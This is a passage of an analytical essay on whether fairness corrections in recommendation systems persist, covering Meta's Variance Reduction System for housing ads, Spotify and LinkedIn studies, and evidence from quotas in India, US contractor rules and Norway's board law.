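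The same LinkedIn paper raises a different problem with using exposure as the measure. People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests further profiles to someone viewing a member's page, can bring members unwanted connection requests and spam if it recommends them too often. The simulated connection networks counted every new connection as a gain, but on a real network some of the response to extra exposure may harm the people the correction is supposed to help.

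### What Spotify's listening data can show

If listeners who hear more women artists through recommendations then choose more women themselves, r is negative, and a platform could gradually relax its correction. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, looked for this link among 200,000 paying Spotify users in the US. Later papers cite their study as evidence that recommendations change what people choose.

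The researchers divided each person's listening over 28 days in September 2018 into recommended plays, which came from playlists made by editors or algorithms, and organic plays, which were tracks the listener had searched for or taken from their own library. They then used a regression to predict women's share of a person's organic plays from women's share of their recommended plays, controlling for the listener's age, gender and favourite genre.

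People who heard more women in recommendations also chose more women. The model explained about 37% of the variation between listeners. The link between organic plays and algorithmic playlists was stronger for men than for women, and stronger for people in their twenties than for those over 45. (The paper also states that listeners over 45 who heard more recommended women chose fewer women themselves. The published coefficients show only that the link was weaker for this age group, not that it was reversed.)

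This design can't support a causal claim. The paper calls the organic plays "future" listening, but both kinds of play come from the same 28 days. Spotify's algorithms learn from what people choose, so the influence could run entirely from listeners to recommendations. Suppose one listener picks women artists 40% of the time, another picks them 10% of the time, and the recommender copies these shares. Recommended and organic listening would then match, even if no recommendation had influenced anyone. Controlling for favourite genre doesn't solve this, because two fans of the same genre can differ in how many women they listen to.

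Even the recommended share partly reflects listeners' choices. A play counted only if it lasted at least 30 seconds, so a listener who quickly skipped recommended songs by men would appear to have been recommended a larger share of songs by women. Epps-Darling and colleagues acknowledge that their results "are not causal" and suggest further work with causal methods or careful experiments.

In a second Spotify sample, taken in April 2020 without any deliberate test, women and mixed groups had 23.6% of recommended plays and 21.8% of organic ones. The recommendations were slightly more balanced than what people chose for themselves, but the figures don't show whether the recommendations influenced those choices.

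### How Meta's system adjusts bids

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) is the closest known case of an audit cycle running continuously on a large platform. It influences who sees housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram by correcting ad auctions. These are related to search results because an auction ranks adverts for one person and shows the winner.

Meta agreed to build the system as part of a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US government filed a complaint alleging that Meta's housing advertising discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court approved the settlement six days later. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the law, and stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts.

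Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Meta, describe how it works:

1. **Set the target.** The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen an advert on Meta's platforms. The system adds up all the adverts these people saw over the past 30 days and calculates the share that went to each group. That share is the target.
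2. **Measure the gap.** Once the advert is running, the system counts its impressions, meaning the times it appears on someone's screen, for each group. It adds random noise to protect privacy. The gap, which Meta calls variance, is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the target. If the target is 50% women and 50% men, and the advert goes 40% to women and 60% to men, the gap is 10%.
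3. **Decide whom to favour.** Each time the advert could appear to someone, a trained model receives a numerical summary of that person's past activity and the direction of the current gap. It predicts whether showing the advert to them would narrow the gap. One model does this for gender and another for race, and the system raises the bid only if both agree.
4. **Change the bid.** An advert's total in the auction is the advertiser's bid plus a score for quality. The system multiplies the bid by a fixed number. Meta chose a multiplier that would have brought a housing advert to the top of about 40% of past auctions. A stronger version of the system also lowers the bid whenever it doesn't raise it.
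5. **Measure again.** The auction produces new impressions, and the system updates the gap.

For example, a housing advert with a bid of 10 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 12, so it loses to a rival with a total of 14. If the system multiplies the housing advert's bid by 1.3, its total rises to 15 and it wins.

The system uses BISG to estimate race from surname and location. Williams (2023), in *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl*, told the court on the government's behalf that Meta would use these estimates only for aggregate measurements. The models that decide on bids never receive an individual's gender or race.

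In the linear model, the operator changed the correction in proportion to the gap. Meta's models receive only the direction of the gap, so they respond to a gap of 1% as strongly as to one of 20%. A controller that switches like this normally keeps swinging from one side of the target to the other. Here the swings shrink, because the gap is measured over all of the advert's impressions so far and each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

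The same averaging also makes early errors slow to disappear. Suppose 40% of an advert's first 500 impressions go to women and the target is 50%. If the system then sends 55% of new impressions to women, the gap falls to 5 percentage points after 250 new impressions and closes after 1,000. The measured share can then stay near its target while the bids keep switching up and down.

Timmaraju and colleagues designed the models on the assumption that changing a bid does not affect what people do later. This could be wrong, since the activity summaries come from a model trained on clicks and Meta refreshes them daily. But the system can work without correct predictions. If users' responses counteract its adjustments, it keeps adjusting bids until the gap closes or it reaches the limit of what bids can do. The user response would then appear in how much the system has to adjust bids, not in the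 gap. Estimating r would require Meta to publish how often it raises and lowers bids and how that changes over the months.

The target also depends on behaviour, because it counts adverts seen rather than people. If women were half of the eligible audience but saw 60% of the adverts shown to it, the target for women would be 60%. If they then spent less time on Facebook, the target would fall, and the system could measure no gap even as fewer housing adverts reached women. FairCo has the same weakness when a group's estimated merit declines.

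### Meta's own trial

Meta tested the system on live adverts for two weeks. It compared how many adverts had a gap above 10% with and without the system, counting only those with at least 300 impressions. The table shows the percentage reduction and the reduction Meta's simulator had predicted.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
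| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions. For example, if 20% of adverts had exceeded the limit before, a 54% reduction would leave about 9% exceeding it.

The simulator overstated every effect by a fifth to two-thirds, although it replayed records of real auctions. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to delays and overheads in the live system, and to auction dynamics that the simulator doesn't fully reproduce. Simulations of music listeners or job seekers use much less detailed information about the platform, so their errors could easily be larger.

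The measure improved rapidly in the first few days, then levelled off. Timmaraju and colleagues report that results usually take two weeks to stabilise, the full length of the trial. The trial therefore shows the measure approaching a steady level but not how long it stayed there.

### Compliance targets and outside checks

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed targets with Meta, and that the company would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the targets, each of which is the minimum percentage of housing adverts whose gap must stay within a limit.

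| Adverts counted | Limit on the gap | Target for gender | Target for estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 10% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | 5% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks the results every four months. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. It recalculates the gaps from totals that Meta supplies and compares them with the targets. Guidehouse can't inspect Meta's internal data, runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs.

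Imana and colleagues identify two ways Meta could meet these targets without helping many people. First, the measure counts impressions, so an advert that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman has no gap. Second, the targets count every advert equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Among the 32,867 political adverts they examined, the largest 19% received almost 79% of all impressions, and Meta could exempt all of these from the correction and still meet the 81% target for race. They don't claim that Meta uses this loophole.

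They also ran the first independent tests of the system on real adverts. In each of 36 experiments, they ran two copies of the same advert for 24 hours each, with a $20 budget per copy. They labelled one copy as a housing advert to switch the correction on. The adverts were actually for golf, hair products, university courses and the like, because leaving the label off a genuine housing advert would have broken Meta's rules. The target audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women.

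Half of the experiments measured race, and in all 18 of them the gap was above 10% without the correction. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender gaps needed little correction, because 15 of the 18 were already below 5%. Individual adverts reached a small gap within a day, while Meta's overall figures took two weeks to level off.

This evidence for the correction is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's target, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected adverts. Those audiences will tend to be close to their own average, whatever it is. The experiments show that the system brings the audiences of very different adverts closer together, but not that the resulting audience matches the eligible one. The researchers estimated a target of 42% Black and 58% White, although the lists they had uploaded were evenly split. They attribute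 the difference to how many people on the lists Meta could match to an account.

### What the correction costs

The average corrected advert reached 9.8% fewer people than its uncorrected copy and cost 12% more per person reached. Meta's system bids more for people in the under-served group, and the extra money comes out of the advertiser's budget.

A smaller gap can therefore mean that both groups see an advert less often. Imana and colleagues examined six comparisons using the hair-product advert, which Meta's normal algorithm shows mostly to Black women. In four of them, both groups saw the advert less often with the correction than without it, but an audit that measured only the gap would count all four as improvements.

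Splitting the budget can avoid this loss. When the researchers split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, they reached more people in every group in the great majority of comparisons. A split budget needs no repeated measuring and bidding, so there is no cycle that might fail to settle. But it doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and Meta would have to divide the budget because most advertisers don't know the race or gender of the people they are targeting.

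Advertisers are users of the platform too, and some might advertise less housing on Meta if each viewer costs 12% more. Neither Meta nor the independent researchers measured this response. Imana and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich and colleagues showing that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. Measuring the gap would not detect a drop in housing adverts, because the gap compares groups only within the adverts that still run.

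The gap also does not measure whether anyone wanted the advert or found a home through it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends asking people which adverts for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance. Asking them repeatedly would also directly record how their preferences change under a correction.

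### Voluntary use and the end of oversight

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which it has no legal targets. Imana and colleagues tested the system by giving the hair-product advert different labels. Black users received 43–44% of its impressions under the housing label and 55–60% under the job or credit label, which is not far below the 60–65% they received without any correction. The test used one advert shown to three audiences, so the exact figures may not apply to real job adverts, but the results suggest that the strength of the correction depended heavily on the legal requirement.

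The planned end of court oversight on 27 June 2026 is therefore important. It is unclear whether Meta has since kept using the system for housing adverts and, if so, whether it still aims for the same targets. If Meta weakened the system, comparing advert delivery before and after would be a rare test of whether a corrected outcome sustains itself.

The earlier experiments give some reason for pessimism. Imana and colleagues ran their adverts well after Meta had introduced the correction for housing, yet every uncorrected advert in the race experiments still had a gap above 10%. Years of corrected housing adverts had evidently not made the underlying algorithm neutral. But none of the adverts in these experiments was really about housing, so the algorithm may have learned something from corrected housing adverts that it didn't apply to adverts for golf or hair products.

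### Why live trials can misjudge a correction

Randomly assigning half of the users to a correction normally gives a fair comparison, but only if the two halves don't affect each other. On a hiring site they do, because users in both halves are looking for the same candidates.

Suppose women on the site have time to accept 200 messages a week. Before the correction, 100 of these come from each half of the recruiters. The site then corrects the lists for one half, who respond by writing to women 50% more often. If women accept the same proportion of messages from both halves, they now accept 120 from the corrected half and 80 from the other. The trial would suggest that the correction had raised accepted messages by 50%. When the site extends the correction to everyone, the gain disappears because each half gets 100 again.

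Shared data can instead make the correction look weaker than it is. If one ranking model learns from all recruiters, messages prompted by the corrected lists will raise women's scores in the uncorrected lists too, making the two halves of the trial more alike. Both problems could have affected LinkedIn's trial, and neither can be detected from its totals for all InMails.

In its trial, Meta randomly assigned adverts to be corrected or left uncorrected, but adverts from both groups could compete for the same people. When the system raised a corrected advert's bid for a woman, that advert might have beaten an uncorrected housing advert that would otherwise have reached her. That would have widened the gap for the uncorrected advert and exaggerated the system's benefit. Imana and colleagues showed their paired adverts to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this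 exposed each advert to different rival advertisers.

A platform could reduce these problems by assigning each market, such as all searches for nurses in one city, to a single version. Few candidates and recruiters would then encounter both versions. The trial would have fewer units to compare, so it would have to run longer to detect an effect of the same size. The extra time would also allow users' beliefs and habits to change.

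### Audits required by law

Repeating a legally required audit captures users' responses only if what it measures depends on them. Meta's settlement called for results every four months, which is more often than most regulation requires. Its targets covered only impressions, so Meta could have met them even if everyone in the under-served group had ignored the extra adverts.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires repeated audits of automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), for example, covers an Eightfold model that scores candidates' skills and experience against a job and can be used to rank them. The auditor judged that Eightfold's bias testing and results, as of 21 March 2025, met the audit's criteria in all material respects.

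An audit opinion of this kind describes the system on one date. If hiring managers responded to a corrected ranking by trusting it less, an audit of the scores a year later would show the change only if the model had since been trained on their decisions. Two clean audits in a row could therefore mean that the process is stable and fair, or that managers have stopped looking at the ranking. To tell which, a regulator would have to ask for records of whom employers contacted or hired at each position in the list, and how that had changed since the previous audit.

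## What happened after quotas were introduced and withdrawn

Platforms have published almost nothing about what happens when they switch off a ranking correction. But some governments have lifted quotas and hiring rules, and researchers have measured the results, in some cases over decades. Theory alone doesn't predict those results. In Coate and Loury's model, a quota can end a stereotype or entrench it, while in Komiyama and Noda's, a temporary measure is enough because the only problem is that employers lack data.

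### Village councils in West Bengal

In West Bengal, voters elect village councillors, who then choose a chief called the pradhan. From 1998, the state reserved a third of pradhan posts for women at each election, held every five years. Officials listed the councils by serial number and reserved the post in every third one, starting with the first council in 1998 and the second in 2003. They redrew the lists each time, so chance effectively determined whether a council's post was reserved in neither election, one or both.

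Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, checked that officials had followed this rule and that the villages had been similar beforehand. Voters' attitudes had no influence on which councils got a quota, so later differences between councils with and without quotas are good evidence of the quotas' effects.

By 2008 many of these posts were open to men again. Women became pradhan in 18.5% of the open councils that had previously had a quota for two terms, compared with 11% of those that had never had one. The gain after one term was about 3 percentage points and could have been chance. The gain after two terms is also uncertain, because its 95% interval just includes zero.

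The researchers also surveyed about 13,000 villagers in 2006 and 2007. Each villager heard a recorded speech and a short story about a leader. The leader was a man for half the villagers and a woman for the rest, and everything else was identical. Some villagers also took implicit association tests. The table shows the results for men.

| Measure of bias against women leaders | Villages that never had a quota | Change in villages that had one |
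|---|---|---|
| Lower rating of an identical leader (standard deviations) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Implicit link between men and leadership | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Implicit link between male politicians and "good" | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| Stated preference for male leaders (points on a 10-point scale) | 1.45 | +0.21 |

Men came to see women as more competent, but they did not like women leaders any more than before. Their stated preference for male leaders grew slightly, which Beaman and colleagues interpret as a protest against being forced to elect a woman. That increase is only weakly significant and came entirely from councils where the post of pradhan was reserved for a woman from the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable. Women's attitudes changed little overall, although women living under their first female pradhan linked leadership with men more strongly than before.

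The best test of whether the effects lasted comes from villages whose only quota ended in 2003, at least three years before the survey. Men there still had a weaker implicit link between men and leadership. They also rated the hypothetical woman leader more favourably, but that difference could be due to chance.

Opinions of real leaders took longer to improve. Men rated the first woman to hold a reserved post 0.2 standard deviations below other pradhans, although her villages had received more public works, of similar quality, and residents were less likely to report paying bribes. The second woman's ratings matched those of male pradhans. Satisfaction measured after one term would have made the quota appear to be failing. An operator who measures user response one round after a correction could be misled in the same way.

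Voters' changing beliefs may not be the whole explanation. Parties could have found stronger candidates by the second term, and some villagers may have assumed the woman had won on merit because they didn't realise the post was reserved again.

### Mumbai's wards

In Mumbai, a much larger gain followed a single reserved term. The city reserves council seats for women by lottery, for one election at a time. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, looked at seats open to everyone in 2002 and compared those that had been reserved in 1997 with those that had not. Women won 21.6% of the previously reserved seats and 3.7% of the others, according to Siasat's *Women win more than quotas*, a news report on the study.

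Previously reserved wards were also more likely to have at least one woman running (73%, compared with 36% of other wards). But this explains only part of the difference in how often women won. Among wards where a woman ran, women won about 30% of those previously reserved and 10% of the others.

Bhavnani suggests that the quota brought in women who could win open elections and taught parties that women could win. In a later paper, *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?* (2016), Bhavnani attributes most of the gain to women who already held the seats. If so, the result could have lasted without any change in voters' opinions of women in general. It might also fade when those women retire, but the study covers only one election after the quota.

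Similarly, B candidates on a hiring site who got their first jobs through a correction would keep the experience and reviews. They could do well after the correction ended, while new B candidates would be no better off than before it.

### A larger test in rural India

*The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) examined over 25,000 village councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh across four elections. It compared leadership posts open to everyone that had been reserved at the previous election with open posts that had not. The effect of an earlier quota ranged from −3 to +1 percentage points in Rajasthan, and from +1 to +4 in Uttar Pradesh, on a base of 15–19%. The study was large enough to rule out a gain close to Mumbai's.

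This comparison is less reliable than the one in West Bengal because, after 2010, both states tended to avoid reserving the same council twice in a row, so an earlier quota affected which councils were open later. Uttar Pradesh also assigned quotas partly by population. The researchers adjusted for differences between councils and found that future quotas did not predict past results, which they would have done if officials had favoured places where women already did well. Rajasthan's one negative result is weak evidence of a backlash, because it became positive, though uncertain, in districts where successive assignments looked independent.

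Repeated quotas did not produce steadily larger gains. In Uttar Pradesh, councils with quotas in both 2010 and 2015 did no better in 2021 than those with a quota only in 2015. Councils with three quotas in a row gained about 12 points, but Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood doubt this result because gains disappeared in districts with cleaner assignment. But the check they describe covers only the 2005 and 2010 quotas, so it does not directly test the effect of three in a row.

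These findings conflict less with West Bengal's than they seem to. Both studies found little or no gain after one term, and the gain of about 5 points after two terms in Uttar Pradesh is well within the uncertainty around the 8-point gain in West Bengal. The studies differ on whether the second term added anything, but for pradhans the West Bengal data do not establish whether it did.

The researchers telephoned council heads in Rajasthan to find out who was governing. Of the answered calls to women elected under a quota, the woman herself answered 9% and a male relative answered 85%. In open seats, the elected head answered 76%. Voters who deal with a husband or son learn little about how well a woman governs, and the woman gains little experience for the next election.

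But most winners of open seats are men, so that contrast mainly compares women with men. Of the 32 women who had won open seats and whose phones were answered, only five answered themselves. Male relatives therefore seem to take over from elected women with or without a quota, though some women may also avoid calls from unknown numbers. In the city of Jaipur, 32% of women elected under quotas answered, which fits the larger gain in Mumbai but does not show what caused it.

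### Quotas for Scheduled Castes

A quota that lasted much longer also had little effect after it ended. India reserves some seats in its state legislatures for Scheduled Castes, and Bhavnani studied what happened when redistricting in 1974 and 2008 removed some of these reservations. Officials allocate reserved seats to administrative districts in proportion to their Scheduled Caste populations, but must round to whole seats, so two districts entitled to 1.4 and 1.6 seats might get one and two. Comparing districts whose numbers of reserved seats differ mainly because of rounding largely removes the influence of politics and population.

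After 2008, the Scheduled Caste share of elected members would be an estimated 2.3 percentage points higher in a district that had previously reserved all its seats than in one that had reserved none (95% interval −1.4 to 6.0). The reservations had been in place for over 30 years, so even long exposure does not guarantee a lasting gain.

Bhavnani states that the study could reliably detect an effect of 2 points, but the width of that interval implies that it could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. The study therefore rules out a gain as large as Mumbai's, but not a small one. The 1974 estimate is even less certain, partly because it depends on inferring politicians' caste from their names.

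Parties probably caused much of the problem. The earlier reservations did not increase the number of Scheduled Caste candidates in open seats, and parties often declined to renominate sitting members whose seats had lost their reservation. Only 3% of winners ran without a party. Parties moved a few members to seats that were still reserved, so ending every reservation at once might have a different effect.

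The table compares the electoral results. The margins for Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh are calculated from the smallest effects the study could reliably detect.

| Seats | Earlier quota | Gain after it ended (percentage points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal pradhans | One term | 3 | ±4 |
| West Bengal pradhans | Two terms | 8 | ±8 |
| Mumbai wards | One term | 18 | ±11 |
| Rajasthan council heads | One term | −3 to 1 | ±2 to 3 |
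| Uttar Pradesh council heads | One term | 1 to 4 | ±1 |
| State legislatures (Scheduled Castes) | Over 30 years | 2 | ±4 |

### US federal contractors

The strongest evidence for a self-sustaining change comes from employment. Under Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, larger companies with US government contracts had to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. They also had to set goals and keep records of applicants and hires. These duties ended when a company stopped being a contractor, although the general ban on discrimination still applied.

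*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) followed workplaces between 1978 and 2004 as their companies gained and lost contracts. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees had risen by about 0.8 percentage points relative to workplaces that were never covered. In the five years after coverage ended, the share rose by another 0.8 points. The gain was still visible more than a decade later.

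The comparison assumes that the timing of contracts was unrelated to hiring trends, since contracts were not randomly assigned. Before their first contract, future contractors employed about the same share of Black workers as other workplaces, and that share was not rising faster. Officials also awarded nearly all contracts without considering a company's racial make-up. The gains were just as persistent among former contractors that never won another contract, which suggests that companies did not keep up their efforts merely because they expected one.

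Some of the later growth could come from the slow replacement of existing staff. Suppose a tenth of employees leave each year and the rule raises the Black share of new hires by 2 points. The Black share of the whole workforce rises by 0.8 points in five years and by another 0.5 in the next five, even if hiring doesn't change again. With faster turnover, most of the increase would come early. About half of the workplaces in the main sample were in retail, where turnover is usually high, so hiring probably kept changing.

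Miller argues that companies had learned to assess applicants better. If an employer finds it harder to judge Black applicants, it may overlook good ones. Under pressure to hire more Black workers, it can lower its standard or invest in job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools. Those investments remain useful when the pressure ends. Carmody, in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes one piece of supporting evidence: large employers screen more and have a higher Black share of employees. But large employers differ in many other ways, and Miller could not rule out that employers' beliefs had changed or that Black workers preferred workplaces with more Black colleagues.

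An earlier analysis by Kurtulus found an initial gain of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within four years. Miller attributes part of the difference to the comparison group, which included former contractors. If the rule was still leading those companies to hire more Black workers, comparing current contractors with them would hide some of its effect. A platform would make the same mistake if its uncorrected group included recruiters who had recently seen corrected lists.

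Other results are less encouraging. Miller cites research on US police departments in which the gains from court-ordered hiring quotas lasted after the orders ended but stopped growing. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a 2022 working paper, applied an approach based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that gaining a federal contract no longer affected hiring or employment shares for any minority group. This does not refute the earlier finding that gains persisted, since there was no initial gain to sustain, but it suggests that the earlier finding depended on the period.

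### Norway's board quota

Norway passed a law in 2003 requiring each gender to hold at least 40% of the board seats in public limited companies. The quota stayed in force throughout the period studied, so it can show only whether a correction spreads beyond the positions it controls. If the correction does spread, a fair outcome is more likely to last, because the next group of candidates is stronger or employers see them differently.

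Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) found in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* that the women appointed after the law were better qualified than earlier female directors, and that the pay gap within boards shrank. The fear that companies would have to appoint less qualified women was therefore unfounded, at least on the qualifications the researchers could observe.

Other women in business gained little. Young women with business degrees did better after the reform, but so did young women with science degrees, who were much less likely to benefit from it, which suggests that something else caused the improvement. Seven years after the quota took full effect, Bertrand and colleagues found "very little discernible impact" beyond the women who joined boards. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit, according to NBER's *Corporate Board Quotas and Labor Market Outcomes for Women*.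 Seven years may also be too short for new graduates to reach senior jobs.

### How a ranking differs

Extra exposure is unlikely to change recruiters' beliefs much unless they read the profiles and hire some of the candidates. Villagers live with their pradhan for five years and can see whether she repairs the wells, whereas a recruiter may look at a profile for a few seconds, and only the employer who hires the candidate learns how good they are. Even in West Bengal, men's ratings of women leaders improved mainly among those who knew their pradhan's name. But recruiters search many times, so small effects could add up over months.

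Quotas are also public, so voters know that the law has limited their choice, and some resent it. A platform can reorder a list without telling anyone, which may avoid that resentment, at least until recruiters find out. Recruiters may also attribute B candidates' high positions to merit, as some villagers may have done with their second woman pradhan.

Ending a ranking correction also differs from ending a quota. Women can still appear on the ballot after a quota lapses, and voters who have changed their minds can choose them, but B candidates move back down the page once a correction ends unless their scores have risen. Recruiters might now be willing to hire them but never see them, much as voters could not elect Scheduled Caste politicians whom parties refused to nominate. A lasting gain on a ranked site would therefore probably require a change in the ranking model as well as in its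 users. Miller's explanation suggests that if the correction led the platform to collect better evidence of B candidates' skills, the more accurate scores could outlast it.

A platform could test this with a lottery like India's. It could correct the lists in randomly chosen cities for different lengths of time, return them all to the original ranking method, and then compare those cities with cities that never had the correction. The West Bengal results suggest that the platform should follow recruiters for years, because the correction may seem to have failed after the first round of exposure.
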